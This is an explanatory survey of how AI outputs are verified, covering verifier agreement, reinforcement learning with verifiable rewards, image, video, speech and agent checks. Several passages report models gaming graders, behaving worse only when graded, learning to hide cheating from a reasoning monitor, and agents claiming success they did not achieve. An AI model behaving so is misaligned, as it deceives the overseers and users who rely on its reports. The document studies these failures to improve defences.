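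Weaver, a system built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often verifiers agree. If two verifiers are better than chance and err independently, they agree more often the more accurate they are. Weaver combines the agreement rates of many pairs with a small labelled sample, which it uses to estimate what share of all answers are correct. Choosing among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers then trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. This model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computing power for verification.

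The independence assumption is the weak point. Two verifiers that make the same mistakes also agree often, so Weaver would overrate them. Shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Using several copies of one model as verifiers adds very little. If n verifiers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than one copy alone.

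Using models from different companies may not help much either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how far the models share mistakes, because three sensible forecasters who each give an event a 60% chance will have the same error whatever happens, and because some answers seem to have leaked into the models' training data. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

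The evidence closest to verification comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one cheaper judge's confident errors, and combining the two kinds in cascades brought only small gains. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore look for a different kind of check, such as running the code. They should also use labelled outputs to measure how many of the first verifier's false acceptances the second check catches.

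### Search against a scoring program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a verifier to guide a search. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns a score. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator scores each new version, and a database keeps the best ones and some varied alternatives. The model then receives a selection of these and proposes further changes. Unlike simple retrying, this search builds on earlier successes, so the chance of a good candidate can rise as it goes on.

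The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. Anyone can confirm that result with exact algebra. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

Such a search also finds flaws in the evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. Some high-scoring candidates exploited weaknesses in the scoring code, such as too much tolerance for rounding errors, without solving the intended problem. Exact arithmetic and cautious bounds reduce the risk but take human effort to set up. It is also sensible to add a final check that the search did not use, because the search has had no chance to adapt to that check's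 flaws.

### Training on verdicts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verdicts change the generator itself. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* describes GRPO, a popular training method. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts, those two score +1.73 and the other six −0.58. Training then makes outputs like the accepted two more likely and outputs like the rejected six less likely. If all eight get the same verdict, the model learns nothing from that problem.

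Random errors in the verdicts mostly slow this process down. With the verifier from the running example, a correct attempt earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, a gap of 0.8 in favour of correct attempts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this gap, which is the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the false acceptance rate. It predicts that training drives out wrong answers if the gap is above zero, though more slowly as the gap shrinks, and that wrong answers take over if it is below zero. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards matched this prediction.

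Real verifiers make systematic errors, which can do much more damage. Suppose a verifier always accepts one recognisable kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of all wrong answers, and rejects every other kind. An audit would again find a false acceptance rate of 10%. But the average reward is 1.0 for this kind of wrong answer and 0.9 for a correct one, so training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Anyone auditing a verifier for use in training should sort its false acceptances by type as well as count them.

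A rise in a model's accuracy during training doesn't prove that the verifier is good. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with correct rewards and random ones. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 29.1 points with the correct rewards and by 21.4 with the random ones. Random rewards gave other model families little or no benefit, so the training seems to have brought out a way of reasoning that the Qwen model already had. Researchers testing a new verifier should therefore train more than one family of models and include a run with random rewards for comparison.

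Training can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. If 30% of a model's outputs open with a summary but 45% of its accepted outputs do, training on the accepted outputs will make summaries more common, even if the verifier doesn't check for them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. In a toy model, a trait that did not affect the reward increased when it was positively correlated with quality and decreased when it was negatively correlated.

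### How often models exploit the check

Evaluators have caught recent commercial models exploiting checks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. They also ran two versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, on tasks designed to reveal whether a model attends to the grader. The models reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of runs and took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Because the tasks were chosen to bring out this behaviour, the rates don't measure how common it is in everyday work.

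Such rates also can't show why a model behaves well the rest of the time. It may be doing what its developers want, or what it expects a grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues designed an experiment to tell these apart:

1. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two.
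2. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then has to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.
3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. A model that ignores the grader's wishes shouldn't side with the grader in both cases.

The experiments used versions of o3 from different stages of the same training run. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A test involving falsified reports showed the same pattern. Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, but their choices changed much less in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's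 leadership.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the ordinary version and 86 for a version trained in reward hacking. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

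The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it during a training course and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The project was small and used a different model, so its finding doesn't contradict the o3 result.

A model trained on flawed tasks can also learn to misbehave only when a task appears to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests that didn't involve grading. It could carry out harmful requests when Anthropic presented them as graded tasks with a visible grader. A safety test that gives no sign of grading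 could therefore miss this behavior.

Researchers are starting to predict when training will produce such behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework that separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A toy model in the forum post *Physics of RL* gives the same result. If the prediction holds for commercial models, adding more kinds of task won't solve the problem by itself, because being able to guess what the grader will reward helps with all of them.

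### Defences and their evidence

The most direct defence is to repair the verifier and remove faulty tasks, such as those with flawed test suites, before training starts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four test environments without being told to. Developers can't find every flaw in advance, so they should also regularly compare the training reward with the results of a separate audit. If the reward keeps rising while the share of correct outputs in the audit stays flat or falls, the model is probably exploiting the verifier.

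A monitor can look for cheating in a model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor given the agent's reasoning caught 95% of systematic cheating, compared with 60% for one given only the agent's actions. But when they penalised the agent for reasoning that set off the monitor, it learned to cheat without mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. A monitor is therefore more dependable if its verdicts are not used in the reward.

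Other defences are meant to limit the wider harm. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable in that setting. The model kept exploiting the check, but bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Højmark and colleagues caution that this defence is only partial. It also doesn't stop the model from passing the check without doing the task.

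OpenAI has tried mixing a small amount of training on traits such as honesty into the usual process. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model did better on 44 of 53 tests, some of which measured reward hacking. The count doesn't show how large the improvements were. A reward-seeking model might also do well on such tests by recognising what they reward, so a test like Højmark and colleagues' would be a useful addition.

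### Thresholds, abstention and human review

Many verifiers return a score, so someone has to choose the threshold for accepting an output. Coverage is the share of outputs that are accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. A higher threshold reduces coverage and, if the score is informative, also reduces selective risk.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* distinguishes calibration from the ability to separate correct outputs from wrong ones. In a calibrated verifier, outputs given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. If 60% of outputs are correct and a verifier gives every one a confidence of 60%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which outputs to accept. A verifier that gives correct outputs 99% and wrong ones 98% is badly calibrated, but a threshold between those two scores would separate them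 perfectly.

A common measure of this ability is the average selective risk as coverage grows from the most confident output to all of them. Suppose five outputs, in order of confidence, are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. If the three correct outputs had come first, the average would have been 0.13. Training a model directly on a version of this measure gave a better trade-off between coverage and risk than training on correctness or calibration.

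The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with the benefit of a correct output. If using a correct output gains 1 unit, using a wrong one loses c units, and abstaining gains nothing, an output is worth using only when its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). When a mistake loses four times what a correct output gains, the threshold is 80%. The accepted outputs in the first example have only a 69% chance of being correct, so they should then go to a person or another check before anyone uses them.

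Human review costs money and misses errors too. It pays when

chance of error × cost of error × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of review

Suppose a review costs $4, which is what Min and colleagues paid to check one short biography, and an error costs $200. A reviewer who catches every error is worth paying whenever the chance of error is above 2%. Specialists working alone in the DeepFact study missed more than a quarter of the planted errors. If a reviewer catches 72% of errors, the threshold rises to about 2.8%. Expert review costs far more than $4, and the DeepFact study took over 400 hours of specialists' time.

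Even a verifier with low precision can make review cheaper. For the hard problems in the opening table, people would have to check all 1,000 outputs to find the 20 correct ones. At $4 per check, that comes to $200 per correct output. Checking only the 116 outputs that the verifier accepts costs $464 and finds 18 correct ones, at about $26 each. The verifier rejects the other two correct outputs, so reviewers never see them. These figures hold only if the reviewers make no mistakes.

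Some of the budget should go to checking a random sample of outputs that would otherwise skip review, because reviewing only doubtful cases misses the mistakes a verifier makes with confidence. A service that accepts 10,000 outputs a day could check 100 of them each day for $400. After ten days it would have 1,000 labels, enough to notice a fall in precision from 98% to 96%.

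## Checking generated images, video and sound

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of the Eiffel Tower with a red kite above it. The result can be wrong in four ways, and only two of them can be checked against a clear reference.

| What "correct" can mean | Example of a failure | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| The image matches the request | The kite is green | The prompt |
| It is physically plausible | Shadows fall in two directions | Usually none |
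| It is true to a real subject | The tower has an extra platform | Photographs of the tower |
| It is of good quality | The tower is blurred | None, only people's preferences |

Most automatic checks test only whether the output matches the request, so an image can pass them and still look bad. According to *DynEval* (2026), popular benchmarks often give high scores to distorted images that people rate poorly.

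### Turning the request into questions

A verifier can split a prompt into parts, much as a fact-checker splits a paragraph into claims. TIFA, a method from 2023, has a language model write questions about the prompt, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answers them by looking at the image. "Three red cups left of a blue plate" gives six questions:

1. Is there a cup?
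2. Are there exactly three cups?
3. Are the cups red?
4. Is there a plate?
5. Is the plate blue?
6. Are the cups to the left of the plate?

TIFA's score is the share of answers that match the expected ones, so an image with green cups and no other fault gets 5/6, or 0.83. A user who wants the image they asked for needs all six to match. If the vision model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all six right 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the time. A verifier that requires all six expected answers would therefore reject 26% of correct images. It would accept an image with a single fault only about 4% of the time, because the vision model would have to miss the fault and answer the other five questions correctly.

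*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced VQAScore, which instead involves asking a model one question, whether the image shows the whole prompt. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes". Using one question is simpler, but a low score doesn't show which part of the image is wrong.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, combine the two ideas in a method called Soft-TIFA. They write the prompts from templates and use the same templates to write one question for each object, attribute, count and relation. This avoids a weakness of TIFA, whose language model can overlook part of a long prompt, but it works only for prompts that follow a template. Soft-TIFA then averages the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the expected answers in one of two ways:

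- Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n
- Geometric mean = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If five answers each have a probability of 0.95 and the sixth has 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.81 and the geometric mean is 0.65. The geometric mean better indicates whether the whole image is right, because one failure lowers it more. The geometric mean's AUROC was 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

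These scores rank images well, but they don't estimate what share of images are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had an average geometric mean of 44.6 out of 100, while people found only 31% of its images correct in every detail.

### Detectors, and a score that drifted

An object detector finds objects in an image and draws a box around each. *GenEval* (2023) uses one to check images generated from 553 short prompts. It counts the boxes to check quantities and compares their coordinates to check positions. To check colours, it hides the background and passes the object to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The boxes show why a check failed, so errors are easier to trace than with a single score.

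GenEval's rules can be too rigid. If the prompt is "a suitcase under a table", a correct image will probably fail the position check because the boxes around the two objects overlap heavily. Still, when GenEval came out, its results matched human annotators' judgments on 83% of images, and the annotators agreed with one another on 88%.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison two years later with eight generators and more than 23,000 human judgments. The table shows the share of images that GenEval and people each accepted for six of the generators, from oldest to newest.

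| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's code hadn't changed, but its detector was trained on a fixed set of photographs, and newer generators produce images that look less and less like those it handled well in 2023. For Gemini, the 17.7-point gap means GenEval rejected at least 19% of the images people considered correct. It also ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image, while people put Gemini slightly ahead. Papers that use GenEval typically report improvements of two or three points, far less than this error.

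The drift also hid that the benchmark had become too easy. When a language model first added detail to the prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images. GenEval 2 is harder, with 800 prompts that each combine three to ten elements. The best generator got 85% of the individual elements right but got every element right in only 36% of images.

The problem remains when a vision-language model replaces the detector. Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore's scores matched human judgments well for generators older than the vision model it uses, and less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA drifted less, perhaps because it relies on simple questions about single objects, whose answers depend less on the style of the image. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) generates new prompts for every evaluation, which makes it harder for developers to tune a generator to the test prompts, but its results still depend on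 the scoring model. An image verifier therefore needs a new human audit whenever the generators change, just as a text verifier does.

The people in such an audit need enough time. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 15 seconds to compare an image with a short description and find the one wrong word, if there was one. Everyone shown a cloudy sky described as "cloudless" caught the mistake, but only one person in five noticed that a boat described as wooden was not. For GenEval 2, annotators checked each element of the prompt separately, which probably reduces such oversights.

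### Verifiers built for images

General models are much worse than people at judging images. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on ViVerBench, a set of 3,594 true-or-false questions about whether an image is right. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 74.5% correctly, compared with 93.2% for people and an expected 50% for guessing. The best model came close to people on screenshots of software, with 91% against 94%. No model exceeded 59% when judging whether a path through a maze was valid, while people were almost always right.

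Some of the models' correct answers were lucky. When the models also had to say what was wrong with each faulty image, the best overall score fell to 69.3%, and GPT-5's score on mazes fell from 51% to 32%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap is probably smaller now.

The same team then trained a small verifier, OmniVerifier, on mass-produced examples. It started from an image and an accurate description, then created a mismatch either by changing a detail in the description or by having an image model repaint one object. The team knew what it had changed, so it didn't need people to label each example. The training raised a small open model's score on ViVerBench from 57.0% to 65.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's. Training on objects and their attributes also helped with spatial relations, but not with mazes.

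A verifier that must explain its verdict can invent a flaw, as mathematical verifiers do. DeepSeek dealt with this by training a second model to check the critiques. Images allow a simpler solution, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, adopted. The verifier draws a box around the fault, and a fixed rule compares it with a box around the true fault:

overlap score = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

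Two 10-by-10 squares that overlap by half share 50 of the 150 square units they cover together, so they score 0.33. With this overlap measure as part of the reward, a verifier's score on ViVerBench rose from 65.4% to 67.1%. Having a language model compare written explanations gave 67.0%, but each reward took about a thousand times as long to compute.

The paper argues that the rule prevents reward hacking. The rule does prevent one kind, because persuasive wording can't earn points for a box. But a verifier could still learn to box whatever looks repainted without understanding why it is wrong, so developers should also test it on mistakes that generators make on their own.

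### What selecting images gains

*MODUS* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2026) used a single model both to draw images and to locate objects in them. The model drew four images for each prompt and kept the one in which it found the requested objects with the most confidence. This raised its GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.82, or to 0.84 when the model also answered questions about each image. These gains are hard to interpret because they are much smaller than GenEval's own errors on recent generators.

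As with text, selection helps most when the verifier accepts a much larger share of correct outputs than of wrong ones. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) measured the ratio of these two shares for two verifiers on GenEval prompts. The last column applies this ratio to a prompt for which half the generator's images are correct.

| Verifier | Correct images accepted | Wrong images accepted | Ratio | Precision |
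|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA, trained for this kind of prompt | 81–93% | 5–15% | 6 to 18 | 86–95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a general model | 93–98% | 40–70% | 1.4 to 2.4 | 58–71% |

Qwen almost never rejected a correct image, but it accepted about half of the wrong ones. With NVILA as the verifier and at most five attempts per image, the share of correct images from the generator FLUX.1-schnell rose from 66.5% to 81.8%, with an average of 2.3 attempts. GenPilot, a more elaborate system that searches for better wordings of the prompt, had a reported score of 69.6% with the same generator. Image quality stayed the same or rose slightly.

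Selection can't produce an image the generator never makes. On the long prompts of GenEval 2, retrying raised another generator's score only from 30.4 to 34.6. Even choosing the best of five images with the benchmark's own scorer gave 48.7, while a system that also plans and rewrites the prompt had a reported score of 63.5.

Another option is to repair the image. OmniVerifier can write an editing instruction to fix a fault it finds. The generator then edits the image, and the verifier checks the result. On a set of complex prompts, Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen-Image's score from 67.5% to 71.8% with up to ten such rounds. Generating ten separate images and choosing the best one scored 69.3% and took about twice as long.

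### What selection distorts

Images selected by a verifier are harder to judge than ordinary ones. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of improving the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One was to generate 16 images and have a vision-language model pick the best. The other was to generate one image from a version of the generator trained with GenEval's detector as its reward. Three kinds of judge then assessed the same 796 images.

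| Judge | Best of 16 | One image from the trained version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% |

People preferred the trained version by 5.5 points. The detector doubled that lead, and the vision-language model reported practically no difference.

Each automatic judge favoured the method that had used a similar model. The detector passed 90% of the trained version's correct images but only 79% of the correct images among the picks. The vision-language judge passed 35% of the wrong picks, compared with 19% of the trained version's wrong images. A model similar to the vision-language judge had chosen each pick from 16 images, so most of the remaining mistakes were ones that such models miss. An audit should therefore include images that the system has selected, and the judge should be a person or a different kind of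 model from the one that selected them.

The results also differed greatly between prompts, which the averages don't show. When a prompt specified a position, such as one object left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the original generator only 52% of the time. A single image from the trained version was correct 92% of the time. For the other four-fifths of the prompts, three images from the original were about as good as one from the trained version.

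Selecting for quality causes a different distortion. There is no reference answer for how attractive an image should be, so developers train a model to predict which of two images people will prefer. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. It scores each image, and the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one. Because this model doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt, the developers added separate scores for missing content and unwanted additions, and a penalty for known forms of reward hacking.

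Without such additions, maximising a preference score makes images look alike. *Flash-BoN* (2026) used an older preference model, ImageReward, to select images during a five-minute search. The score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 with the first batch of candidates and then barely moved, while the selected images drifted towards one narrow style whatever the prompt. In *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), a method that steers the generator towards high scores returned four good images with nearly the same composition.

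Xu and colleagues found a much smaller loss of variety, between 1% and 5%, when they kept the first image that NVILA accepted. This is probably because a pass mark treats all acceptable images alike, whereas searching for the highest score repeatedly favors images with the same few features. Setting a minimum score and choosing freely among the images above it should therefore give a more varied set.

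### Whether a video obeys physics

A video has to match its prompt, and its events have to unfold believably. People judge the match about as consistently for videos as for images. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* reports agreement between raters of 0.70 for videos and 0.72 for images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

One automatic check that takes little compute scores several frames of a video as separate images and averages the results. This can confirm that a glass and a table are present, but the average would be the same if the video ran backwards and a broken glass reassembled itself.

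In *VideoPhy* (2024), Hritik Bansal and colleagues tested physical plausibility by asking people to judge generated videos of everyday interactions between solids and liquids. Videos from the best model of the time followed the caption and obeyed physical laws in 39.6% of cases.

A second way is to film a real event and use the recording as a reference. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed simple events such as falling dominoes. They gave video models the beginning of each recording and measured how closely the generated continuation matched the real one. Because two real recordings of the same event differ slightly, they filmed each event twice and set the perfect score at that level of difference. No model in the original test reached 30 out of 100, and models whose videos looked more realistic didn't score higher.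 The method suits only events with one likely outcome, since it would penalise a believable video of a coin toss if the coin landed on a different side than in the recording.

A program can also test whether a video follows a particular physical law. An object falling from rest travels four times as far in twice the time, so a dropped ball that has moved 20 pixels after 6 frames should have moved about 80 after 12. This works even if nobody knows the size of the ball or the speed of the recording. It requires a fixed camera, a ball that stays at the same distance from it, and little air resistance. Each law needs its own test.

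Automatic judges of physics are still weak. On ViVerBench's questions about how physical scenes change, the best model was right 68% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on the benchmark as a whole, scored only 53% on these questions, close to guessing. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of a model's physics scores.

### Speech and music

Generated speech usually has an exact reference, because the system is reading a script. A speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper turns the recording back into text, and a program counts the differences. The standard measure is the word error rate:

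word error rate = (words replaced + words missing + words added) / words in the script

Suppose the script is "Take fifteen milligrams before bed" and the transcript reads "Take fifty milligrams before bed". One word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. If the transcript instead changed only "before bed" to "prior to bed", the rate would be 40%, even though that change is harmless and the wrong dose could lead to an overdose. Developers of medical or financial software should therefore require names and numbers to match exactly, as well as limiting the overall rate.

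The recogniser may wrongly transcribe a word that the voice pronounced correctly, or guess a mumbled word from its context and so hide a real fault. Comparing transcripts from two recognisers helps more with wrongly transcribed words than with guessed ones. A transcript also leaves out tone, pacing and whether the voice resembles the right person. A model can compare the voice with a real recording of that person, but listeners still have to judge whether a sad line sounds sad.

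The same approach works for writing inside images, such as a shop sign, because a program can read the letters and compare them with the prompt. Bhatnagar used such a program to choose among generated images. Choosing from fewer than six images by the original generator was enough to match one image from a version trained for this task.

A checker rarely has a reference to compare generated music with, unless the user supplies a score or lyrics. If someone asks for two minutes of cheerful jazz at 120 beats a minute, a program can measure the length and estimate the tempo, and a model can estimate which instruments are playing. Neither can check the melody against a correct one, because thousands of different melodies would fit the request.

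Fréchet audio distance, a common measure, compares the statistical features of a large set of generated clips with those of real recordings. It can show that one generator's output resembles real music more than another's, but it isn't designed to assess the quality of a particular piece. A generator that copied existing songs would also score very well, so listeners still have to make the final judgment of most music.

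### Checking text against a video

A verifier can also use transcripts to check what a chatbot says about a video. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. They transcribed each video with Whisper and gave the transcript, title, description and upload date to three model judges.

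The judges marked between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims as unsupported, depending on the topic and the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest and mainly flagged exaggeration. The other two more often flagged details that were not in the text, such as an exact date. Few claims contradicted the video outright. Such errors are hard for users to catch because they would have to watch the video.

However, a transcript leaves out whatever appears only on screen. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello therefore gave one of the judges the video itself for about 1,000 of the claims. The share of supported claims rose from 50% to 62.6%, a net gain equal to roughly a quarter of the claims that had failed.

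This figure is uncertain because the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the claims and may have accepted them too readily. Most of the failed claims also stayed unsupported when the judge was given the video. But a verifier that reads only the transcript can't tell an invented number from one shown on a slide. It should abstain on such claims or pass them to a model that can process the video.

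### Drawings and parts written as code

All the checks above start from finished pixels or sound. If the generator writes a program that draws the picture, a verifier can read the exact positions and colours from the code. Here are the cups and the plate, seen from above, in SVG, a common language for drawings:

```
<circle class="plate" cx="300" cy="100" r="50" fill="blue"/>
<circle class="cup" cx="50" cy="100" r="20" fill="red"/>
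<circle class="cup" cx="110" cy="100" r="20" fill="red"/>
<circle class="cup" cx="170" cy="100" r="20" fill="red"/>
```

The values cx and cy give the centre of each circle, and r gives its radius. A short program can count three cups, confirm the colours, and calculate that the last cup ends at 190 and the plate begins at 250, with the same result every time.

The code can't show whether the red circles look like cups. A large white rectangle at the end of the file would also hide the whole drawing without changing any of those numbers. So the verifier should also render the picture and ask a vision model whether it shows cups and a plate. That leaves two uncertain questions instead of six. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, both are right 90% of the time, compared with 74% for all six.

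Charts benefit most from this approach. On ViVerBench, the best model judged 76% of charts correctly from the image alone, and people judged 93%. A program that has the chart's code can compare every plotted value with the source table and catch a misleading scale. If the vertical axis starts at 90, a bar for 99 is nine times as tall as a bar for 91, although the value is 9% larger.

Technical diagrams that exist only as pixels still need a judge. *GenExam* (2025) tested images that answer exam questions in various subjects. VQAScore and a similar measure based on CLIP failed to measure whether the images were correct. GPT-5's scores agreed well with experts' scores when it worked through a list of specific points for each question. Someone has to write that list first, as with essays and medical advice.

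Engineers already describe 3D parts as programs, and design software can measure the result. Suppose the request is for a metal plate of 40 by 20 by 5 millimetres with a 6-millimetre hole through it. The volume should be 40 × 20 × 5 − π × 3² × 5, or about 3,859 cubic millimetres. A plate with the hole in the wrong place has the same volume, so the verifier must also check the hole's position. If the request doesn't specify where the hole should go, the verifier can't determine by measurement whether the part is right.

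## Checking what agents and robots have done

An agent's work is harder to inspect than a generated drawing or program, which a verifier can open and examine in full. Suppose someone asks a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software by clicking and typing, to book a table for four on Friday. The run may pass through 50 screens, with the date on one, the party size on another and the confirmation on a third. The restaurant's website may also accept the form and then lose the booking without showing an error. At the end the agent reports that it has booked the table, but agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

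### Three ways to check an agent's work

Benchmarks typically use hand-written programs to check the final state. If the task is to rename a file, a short program checks the disk for the new name after the agent stops. The program always gives the same result for the same final state, but someone has to write one for each task, and it can reject a valid outcome that its author didn't foresee.

A model judge that reads screenshots needs no such program and works with any application. However, it can judge only what the screenshots show, so it may not be able to tell a document with unsaved changes from a saved one. In a long run, the decisive moment may appear in only one of dozens of screenshots. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, reads all the screenshots, or the last 30 if there are too many. A later judge, WebJudge, first selects the ones that seem most relevant.

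Some newer verifiers can use their own tools to open files, query an application's database or take a fresh screenshot, and they choose each check based on what they have already found. This takes more time and computation, and it works best while the verifier still has access to the machine the agent used.

### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026 Microsoft published the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks that reads screenshots and the log of the agent's actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes how it writes a rubric for each task and gives two scores. The process score is the share of the rubric's points that the agent earned. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but reaches a login page and has no password, it gets full marks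 for process and fails on outcome. Separate scores are useful in training because a developer may not want to penalise an agent for an obstacle it couldn't control.

Better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with people during development. Early rubrics contained criteria that nobody had asked for. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify, but the rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points (56%) and failed. Without those three criteria, it earned 5 of 6 (83%) and passed.

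A verifier could also deduct points several times for a single mistake. In another task, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. If the verifier also marks the net worth as wrong, the agent loses points twice for the same mistake. The improved verifier scores each step based on the information the agent had at that point, so it deducts points only for the choice of surname, though the outcome still counts as a failure.

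Two other changes made the rubrics fairer. When a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met, so the Universal Verifier now writes the rubric before it receives the run. It also drops criteria that turn out not to apply. If the task asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight and there are no direct flights, the price criterion doesn't count towards the total.

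To find evidence, a model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the verifier examines the most relevant few for each criterion. An early screenshot can therefore settle a criterion even in a long run. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. The verifier scores the rubric first from the action log alone and then with the screenshots, because a difference between the two scores can expose a false claim. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the page it had visited gave the figure as 2.8%.

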